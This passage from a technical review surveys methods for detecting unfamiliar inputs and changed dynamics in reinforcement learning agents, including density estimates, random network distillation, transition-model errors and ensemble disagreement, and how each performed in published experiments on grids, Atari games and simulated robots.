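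Ensemble members with entirely separate networks share no inner layer, but each may still learn to ignore the same detail. A prior function that takes the raw observation as input partly avoids this problem, because its random weights respond to details whether or not they matter for reward. A moved coin would therefore change each member's output by a different amount. That change might still be tiny if the coin covers only a few pixels, and the weights also respond to harmless background changes.

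## Theory of input-density estimates and transition models

Action probabilities, value estimates and ensembles can reveal an unfamiliar input only if it changes what the networks output. A detector can more directly estimate how common an input was in training and flag it if it was rare. It can also check whether the environment still responds to each action as it did in training.

### Distances and density estimates

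The simplest version fits a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ to data from normal runs. The Mahalanobis score of an input x is

(x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a squared distance measured in units of normal variation, and it takes correlations into account. Suppose two joint angles each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. With λ = 0, the score is 1.05 for (1, 1), because the joints normally move together, but 20 for (1, −1). A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would rank inputs in exactly the same order by density.

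A single Gaussian describes clustered data badly. Suppose an agent always passes an obstacle at position −1 or 1, equally often. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the score is 1 at both familiar positions and 0 in the middle of the obstacle. Kernel density estimation (KDE) avoids this by placing a small bump on every training point x_i and averaging the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − x_i)/h)

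Here n is the number of points, d is the number of dimensions, K is the shape of the bump (often a Gaussian) and h is its width. The OOD score is −log p̂(x), and it depends heavily on h. With h = 0.2, the score is 0.0 at position 1 and 11.8 at position 0. With h = 2, the bumps merge and position 0 has the highest density.

Mittag and colleagues point out that KDE also works less well as the number of dimensions grows. If data are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, a window of width 0.1 contains a tenth of them. With eight dimensions, as in LunarLander, a cube with sides of 0.1 contains one point in 100 million. The distance r to the k-th nearest training point is a related signal with the same weakness. With n training points, it implies a density of k/n divided by the volume of a ball of radius r.

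### Signals that stand in for density

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code with one network, f, and reconstructs it with another, g. Engineers train it on normal data and use the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(f(x))‖², as the score. This error measures how well an input fits the patterns the autoencoder has learned, not how common such inputs were in training. For example, if all the training points lie near (1, 1) and (2, 2), a linear autoencoder that compresses each point to one number can learn the line through (1, 1) and (2, 2). It then reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, although nothing like it occurred in training, while (1, −1) has an error of 2 because it is off the line.

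Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a network φ to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre c. The score is ‖φ(x) − c‖², so a threshold on it defines a sphere around c. Mapping every input to c would make the training loss zero, which designers discourage by removing the network's bias terms and choosing a suitable centre. But training on normal data alone does not determine where the network maps other inputs. Researchers have also used Deep SVDD to decide when an agent should ask for help.

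Random network distillation (RND) trains a network f̂ to predict the output of a target network f, whose random weights never change. The score for an input x is the squared prediction error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². Suppose the target computes 2x₁ − x₂ and every training input lies along the first axis. A linear predictor learns the weight 2 for x₁, but its weight for x₂ stays at its starting value, say 0.5. If (0, 1) and (100, 0) are both new inputs, the first scores 2.25 and the second scores 0. RND resembles the prior functions of Osband and colleagues, which add a fixed random network to a trainable one. If the correct prediction is zero everywhere, the trainable network learns to cancel the random one, and what remains on a new input is an RND error.

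| Signal | Does it estimate a density? | How an unfamiliar input can get a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes, if the data are Gaussian | It lies between clusters |
| KDE | Yes | The bumps are too wide |
| Autoencoder error | No | It fits the learned patterns |
| Deep SVDD | No | The network maps it near the centre |
| RND | No | The predictor extrapolates correctly |

An alarm only requires a ranking of inputs, so a signal can be useful without being a density. But results about densities do not automatically apply to the last three signals.

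### When epistemic uncertainty follows density

In their work on value networks, Sedlmeier and colleagues relied on a conjecture that connects density with epistemic uncertainty:

σ_epis(x) ∝ 1/p(x)

They credit the conjecture to Bishop and cite Qazaz for showing that it holds approximately for generalized linear regression and multi-layer networks. If the conjecture held in general, an ensemble's disagreement would be an indirect density estimate.

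For an agent that estimates the average reward of each grid cell separately, uncertainty measured as variance is roughly inversely proportional to density. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance after n visits is 1/(n + 1). The standard deviation is the square root of this, so it falls more slowly. An unvisited cell has a variance of 1, not infinity, so the inverse relationship fails at zero density.

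The conjecture fails more seriously once a model generalizes between inputs. Suppose the agent fits a straight line to N observed rewards, half at position −1 and half at position 1, with a noise variance of 1 and no prior. The variance of its prediction at position x is (1 + x²)/N, which is 2/N at the two positions it has visited and 1/N at 0, where it has no data. This confidence at 0 is justified if the reward follows a line, but not if there is an obstacle there.

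Even with separate cells, uncertainty depends on more than density. If two cells are equally common but one has noisier rewards, the agent is less certain of the average reward in that cell. The rule also fails when a value estimate includes uncertainty from later states, or when the spread of dropout predictions does not shrink with more data.

### The most likely input may never occur

In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be an unusual input, so low density is not a complete definition of unusualness. For 100 independent Gaussian readings, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. At the centre ‖x‖² is 0, while for a typical sample it is about 100, so the log density is about 50 nats higher at the centre, which is a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ in density.

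Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, because the volume there is so small. Halving the radius of a 100-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰. Nearly all samples lie about 10 units from the centre, and only about one in 10¹⁵ lies within 5. If a fault replaced all 100 readings with their averages, a density detector would score the result as the most normal input possible.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed testing whether the log density is close to its usual value, instead of whether it is high. The test flags an input x when |−log p(x) − H| exceeds a threshold, where H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x). In the example, −log p(x) has a standard deviation of about 7 nats across samples. Its value at the centre is seven standard deviations from H, so the test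 flags the centre.

This test also misses some unusual inputs. The input (10, 0, …, 0) has one reading ten standard deviations from its mean, but its ‖x‖² is 100, so it passes perfectly. Nalisnick and colleagues designed the test mainly for batches of inputs and acknowledge that it misses any alternative distribution whose typical inputs are also typical of the model. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the idea is hard to extend from simple cases, such as independent readings, to general distributions.

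### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

A density is a probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when these units are stretched unevenly. If an invertible function f converts x into new coordinates, the new density is the old one divided by |f′(x)|. In several dimensions, the divisor is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which measures the change in volume.

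Suppose a robot's speed v lies between 0 and 1 and has density 1.5√v. In suitable units its kinetic energy is v², so the energy has density 1.5√v/(2v).

| Speed | Density of speed | Density of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.81 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

The lower speed is more unusual than the higher one if the sensor reports speed, but less unusual if it reports energy. The robot is doing the same thing in both cases, and converting speed to energy loses no information.

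Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density, even when the density model is perfect. For a strictly positive density on a convex space and any continuous score bounded below by a positive constant, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score. Typicality tests fail in the same way because they also use only the density. Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely construct coordinates to match a chosen score, as the proof does. However, they are concerned that cameras and preprocessing steps also determine the coordinates, usually for reasons unrelated to anomalies.

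This also shows that the conjecture about epistemic uncertainty cannot hold in general. Describing the same states by energy instead of speed changes the density p(x), but it need not change the agent's uncertainty about any of them.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because both change by the same factor. The score becomes p(x)/p_B(x), where p_B is a background density that someone must choose to describe how anomalies are expected to be distributed. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that plain likelihood is the optimal detector when OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. Assuming uniformity amounts to choosing a constant p_B, and that assumption depends on the choice of variable, since a distribution that is uniform in speed is not uniform in energy.

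### Image models that preferred foreign images

The best-known failure of density estimates to detect out-of-distribution inputs came from image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a network that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The trained model assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per colour value and the CIFAR-10 pictures 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other kinds of image model showed the same pattern, but a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures.

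Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the asymmetry with a formula from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the training distribution, Q the foreign one and p the model. Then:

average log p under P − average log p under Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The KL terms measure how far the model is from each distribution, and H is entropy. Even with a perfect model, for which KL(P‖p) is zero, inputs from Q get a higher average log-likelihood than the training data if their entropy is lower by more than KL(Q‖p). For example, let P be the 100-dimensional standard Gaussian and let Q have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension. KL(Q‖p) is 180.8 nats and the entropy of Q is 230.3 nats lower than that of P, so the log-likelihood of inputs from Q is 49.5 nats higher on average. Images of house numbers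 are plainer and smoother than images of animals and vehicles, so they correspond to Q.

Researchers do not all agree that the models are at fault. If images of house numbers had zero probability under the training distribution, a perfect model would give them zero density, so the failure would have to come from errors in the estimate. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this premise because even slight Gaussian noise in the training images gives every image a nonzero density.

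*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five earlier types of fix:

- dividing by the likelihood under a background model;
- penalizing inputs on which several density models disagree;
- correcting for how simple an image is;
- testing for typicality;
- measuring how much the likelihood would rise if part of the model were refitted to the single input.

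Kim and Yoon instead add noise to each picture before computing its likelihood, using a separate pretrained network to measure how similar the picture is to the training set and adding more noise to less similar pictures. In-distribution pictures then get higher likelihoods than out-of-distribution ones, as expected. But the method works about as well when the density model receives only the noise, so the useful information seems to come from the separate network.

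Other researchers have moved density estimation from pixels to the features of pretrained networks. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that likelihood works well there, but that performance depends on the features and was poor with those from convolutional networks. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes density models as worse detectors than dedicated discriminative ones.

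These failures matter most for policies that use cameras. With eight independent Gaussian readings, the centre is only 4 nats more likely than a typical sample, or two standard deviations of the log-density. For policies with few sensors, a more ordinary problem is that normal episodes also contain rare states. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found this in simulated tasks where a robot briefly moves into a stable position and then stays there. The opening movement makes up a small share of the data, so density detectors scored it as more anomalous than the mild faults that came later, and their AUROC fell below 0.5.

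### Transition error and PEDM

A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The transition error is the difference between this prediction and the actual next state, for example ‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t)‖². Rare states can have small errors, because the physics of an opening movement may be as predictable as that of standing still.

A large prediction error, though, can mean either that the dynamics have changed or that the transition was always hard to predict. Suppose a slippery patch moves an agent to −1 or 1 with equal probability. The best single prediction is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 on every crossing, even though the dynamics haven't changed.

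The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues deals with this by predicting a distribution:

1. Run the finished policy in its normal environment and record the transitions.
2. Train five networks, each from different starting weights and on a different bootstrap sample of the transitions. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the next state. Training minimizes ½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)²/(2σ²), where s′ is the number's actual next value.
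3. At each step in use, draw 200 possible next states from each network's Gaussian.
4. Compute the mean squared error between each of the 1,000 samples and the observed next state, and use the smallest as the score.

On the slippery patch, a network should learn a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One of its 200 samples will then usually land within 0.03 of the actual outcome, giving a score below 0.001. But an outcome of 0, which never occurred in training, would score just as low, because a single Gaussian cannot represent two separate outcomes.

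Taking the minimum means that one good prediction is enough for a transition to count as normal. In theory, with enough samples, one would land close to any outcome, so even a faulty transition would score near zero. Haider and colleagues did not see this with 200 samples per network, which is few for states with up to 23 dimensions.

They also tried the likelihood of the observed next state instead of the smallest error, but it worked less well on the tasks with larger states. They attribute this to the mismatch between density and probability in many dimensions, which makes the likelihood very sensitive to small errors. For example, if a network predicts a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.001 and is wrong by 0.01, the log likelihood falls by 50 nats, whereas the squared error is only 0.0001. However, squared error depends on the units of each reading.

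Mittag and colleagues tried another way to remove the ambiguity. Their detector, ACTI, compares the likelihood of a transition with the likelihood of its reverse, in which a second model recovers the current state from the next one. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should partly cancel. But in their tests, this comparison did not significantly improve AUROC over the forward model alone. Comparing each score with its normal value at the same timestep and averaging over 20 steps did help.

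### Disagreement between transition models

An ensemble of transition models offers a second signal, the spread of its predictions. If M models predict next states ŝ₁ to ŝ_M with average s̄, the disagreement is the average of ‖ŝ_m − s̄‖². The observed next state does not appear in this formula. Suppose three models each make one prediction:

| Predictions | Observed next state | Disagreement | Smallest squared error |
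|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.007 | 3.61 |
| −2, 1, 4 | 1.0 | 6 | 0 |

The first row could come from a familiar state in which a motor has just failed. The models all predict what would normally happen, and they are all wrong. The second row could come from an unfamiliar state with unchanged physics, where the models extrapolate differently and one of them happens to be right.

Haider and colleagues found that the variance of PEDM's samples was a consistently worse score than the transition error, with an AUROC of 0.49 against 0.96 on CartPole. They suggest that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes after a fault. A practical advantage of using the networks' disagreement is that it is available before the agent acts, while the transition error is available only afterwards.

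### What the current state cannot reveal

The failure of disagreement is one case of a more general limit. Suppose the dynamics change at step t*, so that the action taken in state s_{t*} is the first with an abnormal result. Let g(s) be any signal computed from the current state alone.

The old dynamics produced s_{t*}, so at that step the signal has exactly the same distribution as in a normal run, and its AUROC is 0.5. For a later step t, let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that a normal run and a changed run give to any set of states at that step. (This is known as the total variation distance.) A threshold on g flags a particular set of states, namely those with g(s) above the threshold. The probability of being in that set differs by at most δ between the two runs, so for every g and every threshold:

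detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + δ

If δ is 0.02, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect at most 7% of changed cases at that step, and its AUROC is at most 0.52. No signal of this type can detect the change until the states themselves differ.

Even when a change in the environment leads the agent to different states, an input-density estimate may not detect it. In the icy maze of Suau and colleagues, the agent slipped into familiar cells, and only the combination of the old cell, the action and the new cell was unusual.

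The proof applies to policy entropy, the spread of value estimates, input density and RND. It also applies to disagreement between transition models, because the policy chooses its action from the current state and any randomness it adds carries no information about the fault. The proof does not rule out early detection when the input includes several past frames, because these contain information about earlier transitions. In that case, the s in the proof must stand for the whole input.

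A good policy can keep disturbances hidden from density detectors by correcting for them. In CartPole, severe disturbances reduced the reward of Haider and colleagues' policy by only 2%, because it corrected for them and stayed in familiar states. Those states gave density detectors little evidence of the disturbances, but PEDM detected them by comparing each action with its result. An operator who wants to repair a weakening motor would want that alarm, though one who only wants warnings of coming failures might not.

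Conversely, transition models can miss unfamiliar states where the dynamics are unchanged. If a robot enters a part of a building it has never visited, its wheels may move it across the floor exactly as before, so the transition error stays low even if the policy cannot navigate there. To cover this case, Mittag and colleagues combined ACTI with a Mahalanobis score for the state and action, but this did not improve detection of the faults they tested, all of which altered observations or actions.

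### Delayed observations

A delay in a sensor is hard to detect because every delayed observation is a real one from a few steps earlier. Consider an agent on a line whose action, +1 or 0, is added to its position. From step 3 onwards, the record contains each observation one step late:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
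| Action taken | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | |
| Recorded position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction from the previous record and action | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Squared error | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All the recorded positions are familiar, so a density estimate would not flag any of them. The sequence of positions is also normal, apart from the repeated 2 when the delay begins. The transition error reveals the delay because the model pairs each movement with the wrong action. At step 5 the error does not reveal it, because the last two actions were the same. If a robot repeated one action for a long time, the transition error would provide almost no evidence of a delay.

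In this example the delay affects only the record, as in the tests of Mittag and colleagues, so the agent still acts on the true positions. If the policy itself received the delayed observations, it would respond too late, and its mistakes could eventually lead it into unusual states.

### A definition based on transitions and its guarantee

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) define OOD in terms of transitions. A transition is OOD if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. They distinguish states the agent rarely met in training from environments whose dynamics have changed, and they want one detector for both.

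A single transition cannot show that a probability has changed. If a floor used to cause a slip on 10% of crossings and now does so on 30%, each slip looks the same as before, and only the frequency of slips differs. Prashant and colleagues' working condition therefore compares the observed next state with the average next state in training. As they intend, this condition also counts highly random transitions as OOD. On the slippery patch, every crossing would differ from the average of 0 and count as OOD, even in the training environment. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, there would be no shift, because no rule has changed.

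One detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the next state into a random code and reconstructs it using that code and the current state. The reconstruction error serves as the transition error, although each autoencoder receives the observed next state as input and could learn to copy it.

They set the threshold with conformal prediction, which compares a new score with scores from a separate calibration set. Suppose there are 99 calibration scores from normal data and the threshold is the 95th smallest. If a new normal score is exchangeable with them (meaning that their order carries no information), it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold in five of them, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. This holds for any network and any distribution of scores, as long as no scores tie.

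Prashant and colleagues instead claim to guarantee that the detector catches a share 1 − δ of OOD transitions, where the user now chooses δ. Their threshold is the δ-quantile of the calibration errors. With δ = 0.05, about 95% of normal errors are above it, so a single network would flag about 95% of normal transitions. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. To reduce false alarms, they use five networks and raise an alarm only if all five errors reach the threshold.

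The calibration data are all normal, so they determine only how often normal transitions are flagged. The claim about OOD transitions also requires that their errors tend to be at least as large as those of normal transitions. This assumption is often plausible but can fail. If a jammed motor stops a robot from moving, its next state may be easier to reconstruct than usual, and the detector could miss every such transition. Even if the assumption holds, the guaranteed detection rate for five networks is only 75%, rather than 95%, because each network may miss a different 5% of cases.

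Anomaly detection requires some assumption about the anomalies, whatever calibration method is used. Le Lan and Dinh cite a result showing that no test can beat chance at telling a given distribution from a completely unspecified alternative.

Exchangeability is also a problem, because neighbouring steps of an episode resemble each other. One solution is to calibrate on whole episodes. If an engineer records the highest score in each of 99 independent clean episodes and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest, a new clean episode has at most a 5% chance of producing any false alarm. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and no longer applies if normal conditions drift after calibration.

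## Experiments on altered games and simulators with dropout, ensembles and policy entropy

A simple way to test an uncertainty signal is to train a policy in a game or simulator, freeze it, alter the environment and check whether the signal rises. The detector is easy to score because the experimenter knows which steps come from the altered version. But a detector can score well merely because the change was very large, the experimenter tuned the detector on the altered version, or the normal data hardly varied.

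### Value networks in a two-room grid

In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents with value networks to cross a grid 12 cells wide and 4 cells high, with a wall between its two halves. In each episode, they placed the agent in a random cell on the left and the target in a random cell on the right. For the altered version, they swapped the agent's and target's sides. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the chosen action's value across ten dropout passes or across the ten heads of a bootstrapped network. They tracked this variance over 10,000 episodes of training, averaging 30 runs in each version of the grid.

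With the bootstrapped networks, the variance in the original grid fell during training and always stayed below the variance in the mirrored grid. Adding prior functions (fixed random networks) widened the gap. With dropout, the variance was higher in the mirrored grid early on, but the order reversed partway through training. Concrete dropout, which learns its own dropout rates, was no more reliable. Depending on when it was run, a test on a single snapshot could have shown dropout either working or doing worse than guessing.

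Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many individual steps a detector classifies correctly, which these averages do not show. They tested it on environments changed by increasing amounts. In the grid, they moved the range of starting cells to the right and the range of targets to the left, one column at a time. They also trained agents in LunarLander with the landing pad in the upper left, then moved it towards the lower right in five stages. The detector flagged a step when the variance exceeded its mean on the training data by more than one standard deviation. This threshold uses no OOD data, but it would flag about 16% of normal steps if their variances followed a Gaussian.

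They scored the detectors on 30 episodes per version using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of OOD steps detected).

| Signal | F1 in the grid | F1 in LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped heads, with or without prior functions | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Concrete dropout, 40 or 80 passes | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

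F1 depends on how common OOD steps are in the test. If they make up half of it, a detector that flags every step has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The lowest grid score for the bootstrapped heads, 0.674, is barely higher. It comes from the smallest shift, which moved the starting columns from 0–4 to 1–5 and the target columns from 7–11 to 6–10. If all columns in these ranges are equally likely, 64% of the altered episodes (4/5 × 4/5) have a start and a target that could also have occurred in training. The test still counts all their steps as OOD, so a detector that correctly recognized familiar states would get a lower F1. By the fifth shift, neither range overlapped with its original, and the score reached 0.958.

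Further training helped the bootstrapped heads, since the gap in variance between the original grid and the most altered one kept growing, but no such gap developed with dropout. Sedlmeier and colleagues point to an explanation from work on image classifiers, that dropout passes are less diverse than ensemble members and each has less capacity.

### Policy entropy in CoinRun and Atari games

To test policy entropy, Sedlmeier and colleagues used CoinRun, in which an agent runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. They trained 40 policies with PPO, each on its own four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum reward. These eight then replayed their own levels for normal data and played new levels for OOD data, with about 10,000 test steps of each kind. The comparison included three detectors that they fitted to images from the training levels.

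| Signal | Median AUROC over eight policies |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the final policy | 0.63 |
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.65 |
| Two detectors based on generative adversarial networks | 0.69 and 0.65 |

The final policy's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, and the early snapshot's from 0.71 to 0.78. These results count against the reasoning behind the signal, which was that training lowers entropy in familiar states and so makes unfamiliar ones stand out. Training did lower entropy on familiar levels, but the final policy separated them from new levels less well than the early snapshot, which had barely begun to learn. The team suggests that the network first learns general visual features and later concentrates on those that matter for reward. If so, an engineer who wanted the better detector would have to save the early snapshot and run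 it alongside the final policy.

*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) reports even weaker results on four Atari games. The normal data came from the trained policy's own play, and the OOD data came from recordings of people playing advanced levels that the policy could not reach. One uncertainty signal was the entropy of the action probabilities averaged over four sub-policies. Its best AUROC across several ways of producing the sub-policies was 0.53 in Seaquest, 0.51 in Ms. Pac-Man, 0.48 in Berzerk and 0.45 in Space Invaders. The maximum probability did no better, at 0.49 to 0.53.

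Bykovets and colleagues had expected both measures to be unreliable, because several actions can be equally good and because PPO usually rewards entropy during training. But the size of that reward cannot fully explain the poor results, since it was twenty times as large in Seaquest as in the other three games, and entropy detected out-of-distribution inputs at close to chance in all four.

### Best trials and average trials

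Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro compared ensembles with dropout and with DropConnect, a variant that sets random weights to zero instead of random units. They ran five trials for each combination of method and alteration. Their main tables list the best trial, while an appendix gives the averages. Some of the results for CartPole and for Pendulum, a game of swinging up a pole and holding it upright, are as follows:

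| Game and change | Signal | Best AUROC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole 4 times as long | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| CartPole, pole 4 times as long | DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| CartPole, gravity 10 times as strong | Ensemble | 0.833 | 0.772 |
| CartPole, gravity 8 times as strong | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| CartPole, a quarter of the force | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |
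| Pendulum, gravity 5 times as strong | Dropout | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Pendulum, gravity 5 times as strong | DropConnect | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Pendulum, a twentieth of the mass | Ensemble | 0.596 | 0.573 |

They conclude that ensembles work best on CartPole. But they report results for both ensembles and DropConnect on only one CartPole change, the longer pole, where the means differ by 0.003, with standard deviations of 0.064 and 0.089. The other CartPole results are for different changes, so they can't be used to tell which method is better. Results can also vary widely between trials, as DropConnect's five AUROCs under stronger gravity ranged from 0.693 to 0.992.

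All the signals did worse on Pendulum. Because Pendulum needs continuous actions, the researchers used a different training algorithm and measured the spread of the actions instead of the values, and either change could have contributed. They suspect the algorithm matters but say this needs more experiments. For one Pendulum episode, they plotted the dropout signal with the threshold that best separated normal from OOD steps. Many normal steps in the middle of the episode exceeded even this threshold, which nobody could choose without first seeing the OOD data.

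The comparison is fairer in Pong, where both methods were tested on the same corrupted images. With the strongest random noise, the best AUROCs were 0.831 for the ensemble and 0.828 for DropConnect. With the mildest of three levels of blur, they were 0.910 and 0.707. Stronger noise was easier to detect, but stronger blur was not. As the blur increased, the ensemble's best AUROC fell from 0.910 to 0.861 and then to 0.841, so a larger change to the input does not always produce a larger spread in the values.

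### Ensembles that learned poor policies

Bykovets and colleagues also measured disagreement on the four Atari games and on four simulated robots. For the robots, they changed gravity, friction, wind and the size of body parts, for example by making legs 1.5 to 2.5 times as large. Each test compared about 2,000 steps from the altered version with 2,000 ordinary steps by the same policy. Besides dropout, DropConnect and ensembles, they tried Masksembles, which switches off fixed sets of units to create a few partly overlapping sub-networks. Each method used four sub-networks or four random passes. The signal was the standard deviation of the four value estimates or action outputs.

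| Signal | Average AUROC over eight tasks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles, values | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Masksembles, actions | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble, values | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Ensemble, actions | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Dropout, values | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Dropout, actions | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| DropConnect, values | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DropConnect, actions | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

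The ensemble's highest and lowest scores both come from policies that had hardly learned their tasks. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the ensemble earned an average reward of 129, compared with 2,959 for ordinary PPO. Its normal runs therefore varied very little, and almost anything else looked unusual, which explains the AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98. On the four-legged Ant, it earned 989, compared with 5,190 for ordinary PPO, and its value estimates disagreed more on normal steps than on altered ones.

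The ensemble probably earned poor rewards because its training method conflicts with PPO. PPO improves a policy using experience that the same policy has just gathered, but each ensemble member trained on the pooled experience of all four members. Sharing experience does less harm with algorithms such as DQN, which can learn from experience that other policies gathered. This may be why ensembles did well in the value-network experiments of Sedlmeier's team and badly here. Bykovets and colleagues say that the weakness seems specific to PPO.

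They also tried training the members separately, each with a quarter of the experience. On the four tasks they tested, the AUROC of the value spread was only 0.16 to 0.34. Separately trained policies have different correct values, so the members can disagree even in familiar states. Averaging the members' actions also worked poorly. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, single members scored 171 on average, but the ensemble scored 0.4.

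One way to avoid this problem is to train several value networks for a single policy. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an ensemble of value functions that differ only in their starting weights, and measures disagreement as the total distance of their estimates from the average. If the networks all learn from the same policy's experience, they estimate the same quantity, so differences between policies cannot add to the disagreement.

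Masksembles had the most consistent scores, but this is not enough to conclude that its signal is better. Each method's normal data came from its own policy, and the Masksembles policies performed much better than the others on all four robots. On HalfCheetah, the Masksembles network also had 384 units per layer instead of 256, because the extra units had helped only this method. A cleaner test would compute every signal on the same recorded steps from one good policy.

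On Ant, the value spread was also high at the start of ordinary episodes, when the robot is still in the air and no action makes much difference. Every episode begins this way, so unfamiliarity can't explain the high spread. Bykovets and colleagues describe their scores as measures of total uncertainty. They did not try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which is the subject of *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* by Charpentier and colleagues (2022).

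In a separate search, they tried 190 settings per method on each robot and scored each setting by its reward and by how well it detected noise in the observations. The noise was twice as large as the normal variation of each reading. Some ensembles detected it well but earned little reward. The researchers note that such noise appears easier to detect than altered physics, so good results on noisy inputs may not carry over to a robot with longer legs.

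### A detector tuned on the changes it had to detect

Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, used random network distillation (RND), in which one network is trained to predict the output of a fixed random network and the prediction error is the signal. They trained a PPO agent to play Breakout on a black background and then made the background grey in six steps, from 15 to 90 on a scale where 0 is black and 255 is white. They gave both RND networks the image features that the policy had learned, because they mainly wanted to detect changes that affect the agent's behaviour.

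Over 100 episodes per background, the errors on black and on grey overlapped too much to be useful. Selby and Staley suspected that the trained network was extrapolating correctly to the new shades. They therefore replaced each output p of the random network with sin(βp), which varies faster with the input and is harder to extrapolate. If p rises from 0 to 0.5, sin(p) rises from 0 to 0.48 and sin(3p) to nearly 1. They tried eight values of β from 1 to 10 and chose 3, which separated the backgrounds best.

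The error at a single step is noisy, so they smoothed it with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate m of the episode's average error. From 250 ordinary episodes they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of this average. The final score is

d = 2(1 − Φ(|m − μ|/σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This is roughly the share of ordinary episodes whose average would be at least as far from μ. Three standard deviations give a score of 0.0027. In one example with the faintest grey, the score fell below 0.005 after about 50 steps.

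A score of 0.005 means a false-alarm rate of 0.5% only for averages over complete episodes. An operator would check the estimate at every step, and early in an episode it is based on only a few steps and may vary more. More than 0.5% of ordinary episodes could therefore trigger an alarm at some point.

The choice of β is a bigger problem. Selby and Staley picked it using the same grey backgrounds they then used to demonstrate the method, so the results show that a suitable β exists for this change but leave open whether anyone could find one in advance for a different change. They acknowledge that they cannot predict the effect of β and that real changes are often unforeseeable.

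### Critics trained to disagree on altered physics

Danesh and colleagues build such foresight into training by also training the critics to miss their targets on data from simulators with altered physics. They tested the method on simulated robots, using algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset, with two critics and five random seeds. They altered the robot's mass, the ground friction or the noise in the starting position, one at a time. After each round of training, they widened the range of altered physics that counted as normal and trained again.

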